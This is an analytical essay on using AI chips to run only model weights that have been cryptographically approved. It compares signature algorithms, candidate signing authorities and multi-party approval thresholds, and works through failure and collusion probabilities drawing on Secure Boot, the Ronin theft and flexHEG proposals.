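*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the public key for chip licences into the circuit itself, so that nobody can change it after manufacture. A root key for approving weights could be protected the same way, but its signature algorithm would then have to stay secure for the chip's whole life. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched, but owners could keep running existing models on those chips for much longer.

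The main long-term danger is a large quantum computer, which could work out a private key from its public key if the signature algorithm relied on elliptic curves, as Ed25519 and most other compact schemes do. The computer's owner could then forge approvals without stealing the key. Two newer algorithms, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are designed to resist this attack. The sizes below come from the standards for both, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024.

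| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Yes |

Even the largest of these signatures is tiny compared with 140 GB of weights. Size matters more inside the chip, particularly in Petrie's design, which repeats the checking circuit thousands of times. A designer could save space by storing only a 32-byte hash of a large public key on the chip and including the full key with each approval.

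SLH-DSA is especially attractive for a root key because its security depends only on hash functions. Weight signing already relies on a hash function to identify the weights, so SLH-DSA would add little new risk. ML-DSA depends on a newer kind of mathematical problem, but its shorter signatures and faster signing would suit issuing keys, which the authority can replace.

In 2022 the US National Security Agency recommended LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware in national security systems, and set 2030 as the date by which such signing should use only quantum-resistant algorithms. Like SLH-DSA, both schemes are based on hashes. They have a fixed supply of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. An authority could accidentally reuse a key by restoring an old backup. SLH-DSA avoids this problem, but its signatures are longer.

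Petrie recommends using several algorithms in each chip in case one fails. For approvals, it would be safest to require two valid signatures, one from Ed25519 and one from a quantum-resistant algorithm, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms. The chip must require both signatures, whatever algorithm the approval names, because if it accepted either one alone, an attacker would only have to break the weaker algorithm.

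## Choosing who signs

Somebody has to decide whose public key goes into an AI chip at the factory. The main candidates are the company that designs the chip, a national regulator and an international body. The table compares them on seven tests, and every entry in it is an inference.

| Test | Chip vendor | National regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to assess a model | Knows the hardware, but has little experience of judging dangerous models | Depends on government or outside evaluators | Would borrow evaluators from its members |
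| Control over built-in keys | Direct | Through orders to vendors or conditions of sale | Only through member states |
| Conflicts of interest | Sells chips to the developers it would judge | May favour its country's own industry or military | Members may trade approvals for other favours |
| Exposure to government pressure | High, especially from its home country | Belongs to a government | Spread over several governments |
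| Speed | Probably fastest | Slower, with formal procedures | Probably slowest |
| Liability | Can face lawsuits, unless contracts or laws limit them | Courts can usually review its decisions | May be immune from national courts |
| Acceptance by rival states | Low | Very low | Highest, if the rivals are members |

### Chip vendors and Secure Boot

A chip vendor already has much of the power a signing authority would need, because it signs the firmware that would carry out the check. CNAS notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA sell chips with many of the necessary features, and that Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone. If the vendor also signed approvals, the scheme would add no new party that could defeat it. It could also start without a treaty, and perhaps without a new law.

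The closest precedent is Secure Boot, a feature of UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern PCs. When Secure Boot is on, the firmware runs a boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, only if the loader has a recognised signature. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, a guide from the Linux firmware-update project fwupd, describes the hierarchy of keys. The PC maker creates the platform key at the top, which authorises a second layer of keys, some from Microsoft and some from the PC maker. The second layer authorises changes to two lists, one of permitted software and signers and one of forbidden ones.

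Microsoft became the main signer through its position in the market. It required manufacturers to ship PCs with Secure Boot on to get them certified for Windows 8. In practice, according to *Managing EFI Boot Loaders for Linux*, manufacturers had to include Microsoft's keys, and unless they added others, only boot loaders with Microsoft's signature would work. In Microsoft's *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance*, Manan and van der Hoeven explain how manufacturers can create, store and retrieve their own keys. The PC maker holds the top key, but competitors of Windows usually need a signature from Microsoft.

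Microsoft manually reviews UEFI code submitted for signing and reserves the right to refuse any of it. *UPDATED: UEFI Signing Requirements* (kevintremblay, 2021) lists the rules. Microsoft rejects test versions and code with a known vulnerability, even if the product never exposes the vulnerable part. It also rejects code under GPLv3 and similar licences, in case they entitle users to demand the signing keys. This excludes GRUB 2, a common boot loader for Linux. The licence rule is sensible, because signatures would offer no protection if anyone could demand the key, but much of the burden falls on software that competes with Microsoft's own.

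Early submitters paid $99 for a certificate that established who they were. In slides for a developers' meeting, Microsoft (2013) warned that this certificate did not prove they were trustworthy or competent in security. Microsoft charged nothing for the signing itself and covered the running costs. A weight-signing vendor would face much larger costs if it tested models properly, and charging developers for approval would give it a reason to approve more models.

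Linux distributions generally use a shim, a small Microsoft-signed program that starts other software. This gives the distributor some power to approve code without asking Microsoft each time. A separate board therefore reviews each shim before Microsoft signs it. The board checks that the distributor keeps its private key in a hardware module, allows only trusted staff to recover the key from backup, and can revoke anything the shim loads. If the distributor loses or misuses its key, Microsoft revokes every submission that relies on it. A weight-signing authority could set similar conditions for any accredited developers that approve their own fine-tuned versions.

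Microsoft has also moved more of the testing outside the company. Pratishtha (2025) announced in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* that from October 2025 submitters would need a yearly security audit by an independent firm. The shim board's review can normally replace this audit. However, Microsoft chooses which firms may do the audits and still makes the final decision.

There is little evidence on how long submitters wait. In comments under the signing rules, one developer said the shim board had reviewed their submission favourably, but they could not enrol in Microsoft's programme because the web page did not load. Another said they had completed the tests and waited more than a week for answers to questions. Two complaints are too few to show how well the service usually works, but both developers depended on a single company to reply.

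Vendor signing would be riskier for AI chips than it is for Secure Boot. Microsoft tells developers of internal software to add their own key or turn Secure Boot off during development, and owners who disagree with its decisions can often do the same. A weight check would have to deny owners these options, since anyone with an unapproved model would use them, so a refusal to sign would matter far more. Microsoft also looks for flaws that experienced programmers can recognise, whereas researchers have no settled test for whether a model is too dangerous to run.

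Conflicts of interest would also be worse. NVIDIA publishes its own models and sells chips to other developers, so refusing to sign a model could lose it a customer or hold back a competitor. Outsiders would struggle to tell which refusals were made for safety reasons. If each vendor ran its own scheme, developers might also favour chips from the vendor with the least demanding checks.

Buyers may also distrust a vendor's signing key because of the vendor's home government. CNAS cites a 2022 report that US officials had ordered NVIDIA to stop selling its top AI chips to China. A Chinese buyer could reasonably assume that the US government could influence an NVIDIA signing key too.

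### National regulators

A regulator can compel developers to hand over evidence, and people who disagree with its decisions can usually appeal to a court. It can also consider harm to people who are not customers. This makes a regulator better placed than a vendor to decide what may run, provided that it has access to enough technical expertise.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a regulator might develop. At first, companies would submit a risk assessment before a frontier training run, meaning one larger than any so far. Later, these runs might need permission, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Before release, independent evaluators would test the finished model. The regulator would then authorise it or demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Signing the weights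 would be a way to make chips enforce the release decision.

Belfield expected the burden to be small because only five to ten companies worldwide would matter, and each would do one or two frontier runs a year. That is 5 to 20 runs a year, but this excludes the quantised and fine-tuned versions, which would each need approval.

**Current legal powers.** No regulator in the US, the EU, the UK or China appears to have the power to decide which weights a chip may run. These regulators' existing powers apply to chips, companies or services.

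The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced AI chips. The licence covers the product, the buyer and the destination, but Ansari notes that the controls provide no way to verify how the buyer uses the chips after the sale. In January 2025 the department also issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule would not have controlled whether a chip could run those weights, and in May the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

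The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power resembles revoking an approval, but developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Ansari, writing in April 2026, describes this as an arrangement with developers rather than a statutory requirement. China comes closest of the four systems to prior approval, because it requires providers of many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. However, these rules cover services offered to the public, so they would not stop someone from running the same weights privately.

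Ansari also found that the US, EU and UK systems had relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. New legislation could give a regulator the power to approve weights, but the regulator would still need staff who could test a model rather than read the developer's paperwork.

**Getting the key into the chip.** A regulator also depends on vendors to install its public key. The US government could order American chip designers to do so. A smaller country would have to make it a condition of sale and hope that vendors valued its market enough to comply. CNAS observes that the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies in a small number of allied countries, so an agreement among them could cover almost all new ones. Buyers in other countries would then have to buy chips controlled by foreign regulators.

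Export licensing suggests that governments can write technical rules that work reasonably well, even if enforcing them is harder. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that the US definition of controlled chips, as revised in October 2023, covered the right products. Buyers who had previously found legal ways around the controls turned to smuggling. But the US uses its chip controls to limit China's progress in AI, and it could do the same with approvals of weights by refusing to sign Chinese models.

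A government could also abuse the key at home, for example by withholding approval from a model that gave politically unwelcome answers. As a safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips in small clusters with limited network connections run anything, so that a government could not use the key to censor smaller models. Criminals could use those models too, although the proposal would set the limit on these clusters near the amount of computing power that criminals could probably get anyway.

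National policy can also change abruptly. The US executive order that required developers to report large training runs took effect in October 2023, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025. If chips had relied on an office created by that order to renew approvals, approved models would have stopped working unless someone quickly took over the office's keys.

### An international signer

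Rival governments are unlikely to let each other decide which models their chips can run. An international body could give each government a say, but existing designs for such a body differ in how much power it would have.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual comparison. It sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield gives its membership as 178 states, so rivals can belong to the same inspection system. But the IAEA does not license individual reactors and cannot switch them off. When it finds a violation, governments decide how to respond.

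The IAEA also developed slowly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states agreed its model inspection agreement more than a decade after its founding. CNAS calls such structures "slow and complex" and hopes that on-chip mechanisms will give governments more flexible options. A signing authority as slow as the IAEA would be a serious problem if developers had to wait for it before releasing a security fix.

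Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and check that countries followed them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries the agency had not found compliant. This follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would be effective because AI chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on its stockpile for long.

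The same structure could work with signatures. The agency would hold the root key and certify an issuing key for each national regulator that met its standards. Regulators would approve models, and the agency would intervene only when a regulator approved them carelessly. This would reduce the agency's workload, but one reckless regulator could approve a dangerous model for chips everywhere before the agency acted.

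Belfield considers an agency of US allies more likely than one that includes China. He cites hostility between the US and China, China's objections to export controls, and American and allied concerns about espionage. Leaving China out would make agreement easier, but the Chinese government would have little more reason to accept the agency's signature than a US one.

Aarne and Petrie design their flexHEG body for states that distrust each other. The body would agree a secure chip design, oversee production and keep a register of chips and data centres. Major states or blocs would keep the power to approve updates to the chip's rules, each with its own key, and smaller states could act together as one approver. The manufacturer would install all the approvers' public keys during assembly. Aarne and Petrie propose this arrangement for rule updates, but it could also apply to approvals of weights.

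If two blocs did not trust the same hardware, each could supply its own security processor. The device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from around 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, though they offer these figures only as an illustration.

They also use a simple model to ask whether two rivals would keep to an agreement. Continued cooperation has a value of 1, and winning an AI race has a value of *W*. Losing and a catastrophe that harms both sides each have a value of 0. If *p* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the probability that the first side to cheat would win a race that didn't, cheating does not pay as long as

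*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, the first to cheat would need a better than 74% chance of winning. If *W* is 2, the required chance drops to about 56%. The result therefore depends heavily on how badly governments want to win, which nobody can measure, and on whether they believe a race is dangerous.

Using chips to enforce the agreement could give an advantage to a state that secretly finds a way around the check on its own chips. That state could run any model while its rivals could still run only approved ones, and it might also be able to block changes that would help them catch up. If the agreement relied only on verification, the rivals could respond by dropping their own restrictions at once. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable. For countries that expect each other to cheat, this is a strong reason not to create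 an international signer.

### The passport directory

States already use a shared system for signing electronic passports in which each state controls its own keys. Each has a national signing key, which certifies the keys it uses to sign the data on its passports' chips. Border officers in other countries need the corresponding public keys to detect forgeries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, runs a Public Key Directory through which states can exchange certificates and lists of revoked certificates. ICAO does not sign the passports, and each state decides which foreign keys to trust.

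A similar directory for model weights would be much easier to negotiate than a joint signing authority. A country could recognise approvals from regulators it trusted and ignore the rest. Developers might then need fewer reviews to sell a model in several countries.

But the directory would not stop a state from approving its own dangerous models. Separate national keys work well for passports because each state has the authority to say who its citizens are, and other states can still refuse those citizens entry. No state has comparable authority to declare a model safe for the rest of the world.

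The technology would also need to change, because border systems can update their lists of trusted keys but a chip with a permanent root key cannot. The chip would need a separate list that its owner's government could update and sign with a key of its own. The directory operator would have little control over what ran, but each government would have a great deal of control over chips in its territory.

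### Separating testing, deciding and signing

Testing models, making legal decisions and guarding keys require different skills, so the work could be divided among four parties.

1. Evaluators test the model and put the hash of the weights they tested in their report.
2. A regulator considers the report and signs a decision that contains the same hash and any conditions.
3. A separate operator checks the decision and uses a guarded key to sign the approval.
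4. The vendor installs the operator's root public key in its chips but has no say over individual models.

Some of these roles already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models without deciding whether companies may release them. Belfield describes a network of such institutes that could share data and specialise in different risks. Rival governments might accept the same test results even if they insisted on making their own decisions. Developers would then not have to repeat every test, and governments would have a common set of facts to discuss.

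The division would also make it easier to assign blame. An evaluator could be liable for a negligent test, and an operator for signing without the regulator's decision. The regulator would have to justify that decision. Without clear rules, however, each party could blame another, and every handover could add delay, as it did for the developer whose shim passed review but got no further than Microsoft's enrolment page.

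*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) argues that whoever holds the licence-signing key a chip trusts is the governing authority. If that is right, moving decisions to a regulator might achieve little if another organisation still held the key.

Their paper concerns licences that give an AI agent a limited amount of computing power. People affected by the agent contribute money or another currency to support or oppose it. The system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which favours broad support over a few large contributions. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each produce

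(5 × √4)² = 100,

while one opponent who contributes 36 units produces (√36)² = 36. The supporters have the stronger side, although they contributed only 20 units in total. If their margin is large enough and the agent meets separate safety requirements, the authority should issue a licence.

But the chip checks the licence, not the vote. The key holder can stop the agent from running by refusing to sign, however many supporters the agent has, or let it run by signing even after its opponents win. Chandra and colleagues are therefore right that the key holder has the final practical power when a chip relies on one signature, and the same reasoning applies to approvals of weights.

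The key holder's power still has limits. In their own design, the hardware also enforces a maximum amount of computing power that no licence can exceed, so whoever sets that maximum has power over the key holder. On an ordinary AI chip, the vendor would have similar power through its firmware key. Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by making the chip reject new firmware unless the approvers had signed it. Without such a rule, a vendor that was only supposed to install public keys could still take control of the scheme.

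Another way to stop the operator from approving models alone is to have the chip require the regulator's signature on the decision as well as the operator's on the approval. But the regulator would then have to protect its own signing key, which the separate operator was partly meant to avoid.

A simpler design would have the operator's signing device check the regulator's signature, so that the chip had to check only one signature. This would stop the operator's staff from using the device without the regulator's approval, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had extracted the key. Under either design, the operator could block an approved model by refusing to sign, so the law would need to set a deadline for signing and let a replacement take over if the operator missed it.

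**Checking the vendor's part.** Even installing public keys needs supervision. Someone at the factory could add an extra key to some chips and then approve any model for them. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a batch contained *n* altered chips, the chance of selecting at least one of them would be

1 − 0.999^*n*.

This sampling gives a 63% chance of detection if 1,000 chips are altered, but less than 10% if 100 are. It could expose a large operation but would often miss the few chips needed to run one forbidden model. Aarne and Petrie also want cameras and representatives of the major blocs in the factories, and a different company or agency to test every security processor. For weight signing, the inspectors should pay particular attention when the vendor loads the public keys.

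Separating the evaluators, regulator and operator offers less protection if all three answer to the same government, which could order a test result, a decision and a signature on the same day. Courts and independent evaluators might make this arrangement acceptable within one country, but they would not satisfy a rival state, which would want its own public key in the chip and a rule that made its signature count.

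## Setting how many parties must approve

A chip can hold public keys for several approvers and run a model only if enough of them have signed its approval. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n approvers must sign. A single signer is 1 of 1, and unanimity among five is 5 of 5. Raising k makes it harder for a thief or a corrupt official to get a dangerous model approved, but then it takes fewer absent or hostile approvers to hold up a safe one.

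Petrie and Aarne set out a short program that a chip could use to check such a rule. They wrote it for firmware updates, but it could probably count signatures approving weights in the same way. The chip hashes the update and goes through the attached signatures. It skips any from parties not on its list and any from parties it has already counted, since otherwise one approver could satisfy the rule by signing k times. It checks the rest against the matching public keys and accepts the update once k signatures have passed.

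If k of n approvers must sign a model, n − k + 1 refusals block it. With 3 of 5, for example, three refusals leave only two possible signers. Unless an authority adds approvers, each extra signature it requires reduces the number of refusals needed to block a model by one.

### The arithmetic for independent approvers

Suppose each approver has a 5% chance each year that somebody steals or misuses its key, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the authority needs its signature. Suppose also that each approver's risks are independent of the others'. These figures are invented.

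Under 3 of 5, a false approval becomes possible if at least three keys fall in the same year. The chance of this is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three approvers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The same sum with 10% in place of 5% gives a 0.86% chance that at least three approvers are unavailable.

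| Rule | False approval possible within a year | Too few approvers available for a decision | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% | 5 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.013% | 27% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1 |

A 3-of-5 rule carries less risk of both false approvals and delays than a single signer. Beyond that, the authority must accept more delays to reduce the risk of a false approval. If it makes ten decisions a year, moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 delays about 0.73 more decisions a year and lowers the yearly risk of a false approval by about 0.11 percentage points. The change is worthwhile only if a false approval would do at least 650 times as much harm as a delay, which might be true for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

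The yearly figures also depend on how quickly approvers notice a theft. Replacing stolen keys within a week helps only if chips also start rejecting the old keys. Otherwise, a thief doesn't need to hold three keys in the same week. The thief could sign a false approval with the first key right away, keep the signature, and add the other two signatures after getting those keys.

Unanimity can also fail because of one careless person. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, describes an online election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic body for cryptographers. Three trustees each had part of the key for decrypting the result, and the system needed all three parts so that no two could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so the association had to void the election and rerun it with a 2-of-3 rule.

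Signing approvals differs from decrypting votes, but a lost key would also block a weight-signing scheme that required unanimity. An approver who loses the key can never sign again, unlike one who is ill and can sign the following week. If changing the list of approvers also requires unanimity, the approver who lost the key cannot be replaced, because the change needs that approver's signature.

### Approvers that fail together

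In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, two digital currencies, from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Every withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators. If each validator's key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least five being stolen that year would be about 1 in 30,000.

The keys were not independent. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, four of the five stolen keys belonged to Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, and the fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* explains that Axie DAO had given Sky Mavis access to its validator the previous November for a joint project. Axie DAO withdrew most of that access a month later, and the thieves used what was left. Breaking into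 one company was therefore enough, so a 5% chance of compromise at Sky Mavis meant a 5% chance of losing everything, about 1,500 times the chance with independent keys.

Sky Mavis then planned to require eight of nine signatures and add more validators (Fortune, 2022). Requiring more signatures would have stopped this theft, but if nine approvers were each absent 10% of the time, fewer than eight would be available for 23% of decisions. Anyone who owned two keys could also block a withdrawal alone. Spreading the keys among more owners would reduce the risk of theft without these drawbacks.

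The approval threshold for model weights would be better based on the number of owners than the number of keys. Petrie and Aarne's program requires the signers to have different names, but a chip cannot detect whether one organisation controls several of them. Somebody outside the scheme would have to check who owns each key, who administers the machines and whether old access still works.

Separate owners may still share suppliers. Suppose all five approvers buy the same hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that exposes every key. The yearly risk of a false approval is about 1.1% with a 3-of-5 rule and 1.0% with unanimity. Requiring two more signatures barely lowers that risk, but it raises the chance that too few approvers are available to sign from 0.86% to 41%. Using devices from different manufacturers would be a much better way to reduce the risk.

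A separate firmware key can cause the same problem. If a chip vendor can on its own change the weight check, and its key also has a 5% chance of being compromised, the total risk under a 3-of-5 rule is at least 5%. The check can also fail without a stolen key. Ansari describes flexHEG's guarantee processor, the second chip that enforces the rules, as a single point of failure. An owner who defeated that processor would need no signatures.

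Governments that choose their own suppliers may still act together. In November 2026 the US and nine partners, including the UK, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, adopted a shared security framework for AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration is about supply chains, so it does not show how these countries would vote on models. But partners that coordinate their security would be a poor choice for an authority that wanted ten independent approvers. If three of five approvers usually followed Washington, the US could approve or block any model through them.

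The 10% figure suits an approver whose signing device has broken or whose staff are away, since another attempt may succeed a few days later. It doesn't cover refusal either, because a government that objects to a model can refuse every time.

### Aarne and Petrie's rule for updating chips

Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed published treatment of these choices for AI chips, though they write about firmware and the rules it enforces rather than approvals of single models. In their basic arrangement, every approver must sign a new version of the rules, and each version expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

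They favour unanimity because a government can then be sure that rivals will not impose rules on its chips. Unanimity also makes rule changes more likely to reflect a shared view of the risks than one side's political aims. But negotiations take longer with more approvers, while AI develops quickly. A new restriction also needs the consent of the most risk-tolerant approver, so the rules may be weak.

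A supermajority would allow tougher rules. States could have different numbers of votes, and large multinational companies might negotiate votes as well. But a supermajority could vote to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to force that state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes alone. They put this number at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1, because withholding only n − k votes leaves the k needed to approve a change. A supermajority might still attract states that worry about one country becoming too powerful, if each is unsure whether it will be the one outvoted.

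Expiry dates force owners to install new rules, because the chip has a clock and locks down if its firmware expires before it receives a new version. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with lifetimes of about a month, so that the approvers can fix early bugs, and lengthening them as the firmware becomes more stable. They also consider letting chips report which version they have and relying on governments to punish owners who fall behind. But an owner could report the new version and then secretly return to the old one. Even if the chip prevented that, a state could delay its own update until everyone else had installed theirs.

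Under lockdown, any one approver could threaten to stop every chip by refusing to sign the next version. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could use this power to disable everyone else's. The extension rule is meant to remove the threat by letting any one approver extend the old version, so that chips would stop working only if every approver refused.

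But a single approver could then cheat by joining the others in signing a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies.

- More approvers could have to sign an extension. With three blocs and a majority rule, however, two blocs could refuse together and demand concessions from the third.
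- Chips could prove to outsiders which version they had loaded. A state might claim that some of its chips had gone missing and run the old version on them in a secret data centre.
- Each approver could keep its private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

The third remedy would be hard to verify. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves an approver signed something, but proving that the approver did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. An approver could cheat by keeping one undeclared backup of the key, so inspectors would have to be present when the key was created.

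Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the argument that AI development should require every major party's consent because it could endanger all of humanity. They think a veto for each party would be more practical if it affected only chips used for research and development. Chips running existing models, especially in critical systems, could keep operating under fixed rules that did not allow research.

Such rules could serve as the restrictive baseline that flexHEG chips fall back to when their current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because later rules could not take away the computation it allowed. The baseline would make deadlock less harmful, and states might accept a k-of-n rule more readily if they could still use their chips after being outvoted. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research,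 and they expect a baseline to be very difficult to implement in early versions of flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne add that if the baseline had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

Limits on future rules would further protect states. According to Petrie and colleagues, flexHEG's originator, David Dalrymple, wanted the first ruleset to prevent later ones from making chips report to an authority. A ban on unfair rules is hard to express precisely enough for a chip to apply. Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet, which lets rules become only more permissive, more feasible. After a serious accident, for example, governments might ban all large computations and then allow particular types as they learned more. This closely resembles weight signing, because each approval of a model is an exception to a general ban.

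### Voting on models instead of rules

Requiring unanimity makes new restrictions harder to impose, but if approvers vote on models instead, it makes models harder to run. The most risk-tolerant approver can block a restriction, while the most cautious or most hostile approver can block a model. A government that wants a veto over new rules may not want its rivals to have one over its models.

Votes would also be much more frequent. With three-month lifetimes, approvers would sign about four rule updates a year. Belfield's low estimate covered only frontier training runs, and a scheme that included more models would require more votes. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, cite a Stanford count of 59 notable models released by US developers in one year. If five approvers were each unavailable 10% of the time, requiring unanimity would delay about 24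 of the 59, while a 3-of-5 rule would delay about one every two years. These figures leave out fine-tuned and quantised versions, which could raise the number of votes into the thousands.

Few governments could review so many models properly. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal centre for testing AI at $15 million, or about $250,000 for each of the 59 models if the centre did nothing else. The UK's institute has nearly $90 million. Approvers with less money would probably rely on these two institutions' test results. Requiring five signatures would then protect against stolen keys but do little against a mistaken test, since all five approvers might have read the same report.

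An authority could require fewer signatures for less important decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for firmware, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within agreed limits. For model weights, the authority could require four of five signatures for a new frontier model and two of five for a quantised version of one already approved. But two corrupt approvers might label a dangerous new model as a minor version. To prevent this, the four approvers of the original model could name the versions that qualify for the easier rule, or specify a conversion process that others could repeat exactly.

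Signing two versions is less of a problem for models than for rules, because a chip should have only one current ruleset but can have thousands of approved models. The comparable danger for models is that approvers sign two approvals with different conditions for the same weights, and an operator uses the looser one.

Higher thresholds make contradictory approvals harder to produce secretly. Any two groups of k approvers chosen from n must share at least 2k − n members. With 3 of 5, one approver who signs both versions could be enough, because two honest approvers could sign one version and two others the second. With 4 of 5, at least three would have to sign both. With 2 of 4, two separate pairs could issue contradictory approvals without anyone signing twice, so the threshold should always be more than half the number of approvers.

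Deadlock would also do less immediate damage if model approvals never expired, since existing models would keep running. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always run certain workloads once particular authorities had approved them, although those authorities could then never withdraw their approval.

### When a state refuses every rival's model

Suppose the US and China are two of five approvers, and each refuses every model from the other. If all five had to approve each model, no American or Chinese model could get a new approval. Since these countries produce most of the leading models, this rule would stop almost all progress, whether or not the models were dangerous.

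China and the US already restrict each other's AI models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that China has not approved any American models for domestic use, though researchers there reach them through foreign proxies. He thinks the US is moving towards a ban on Chinese models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), says the US government gave notice in October 2026 of an order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian systems. That order applies to American agencies, but under a unanimity rule, an American refusal would keep a new DeepSeek model off every chip that enforced the scheme, including chips in China.

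Under a 3-of-5 rule, if one state refuses to sign, three of the other four must approve. If each approver is unavailable 10% of the time, the refusal raises the chance of having too few signatures from 0.86% to 5.2%. If one ally also refused, the chance would rise to 27%, and if two did, approval would be impossible. A 3-of-5 rule therefore still works when one government refuses, but probably not when its allies join it.

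A threshold short of unanimity may also be unacceptable to a government that is outvoted. If China refused an American model because its tests had found a real danger, it would not want chips elsewhere to run the model just because three other approvers had signed. The authority could require governments to give reasons based on agreed tests, but a chip cannot check whether those reasons are sound, so other states would need some political way to punish a refusal made in bad faith.

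Self-interest might discourage some vetoes. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. If an American veto stopped new Chinese models everywhere, US companies would lose access to them too. But the US has still moved towards a ban at home.

Another option is to let a state's refusal block a model only on chips in that state's territory. This would remove the reason to veto models for commercial advantage, but no state could stop a dangerous model from running abroad, which is also the weakness of a passport-style directory.

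Neither the US nor China seems ready to let the other vote on its models. By November 2026, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) had reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found that a planned mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not operating. In September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quoted Trump telling reporters that he was "not looking to open it up", referring to US work on AI. A shared approval system would require much more from both sides than an incident warning.

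### When two blocs combine against the third

Suppose three blocs have one approver each, and two of them collude. Under a 2-of-3 rule, those two can approve their own models and refuse the third bloc's until it shares its technology or makes some other concession. The table's figures for this rule, a 0.73% chance of false approval and a 2.8% chance of having too few approvers, don't measure the risk of such collusion.

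If approval must be unanimous, the third bloc can veto the others' models, but either of them can veto its models alone. Under a 1-of-3 rule, the third bloc can approve its own models, but so can the others, and a thief would need only one key. Any rule with three approvers lets two colluders force an approval, block one, or do both.

To prevent both, approval must take at least three signatures and blocking must take at least three refusals. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so there must be at least five approvers. To stop c colluders from either approving or blocking on their own, an authority needs at least 2c + 1 approvers, with c + 1 signatures required. A commenter on Schneier's post used this reasoning to argue that the cryptographers should have chosen 3 of 5 instead of 2 of 3.

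The three blocs could therefore add two neutral approvers and require three of the five signatures. Two colluding blocs would then need a neutral approver's help to approve or block a model, and would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten one. If each neutral approver had a 5% chance of giving in during a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. That is far from safe, but under a two-of-three rule the colluding blocs could approve or block models without any help.

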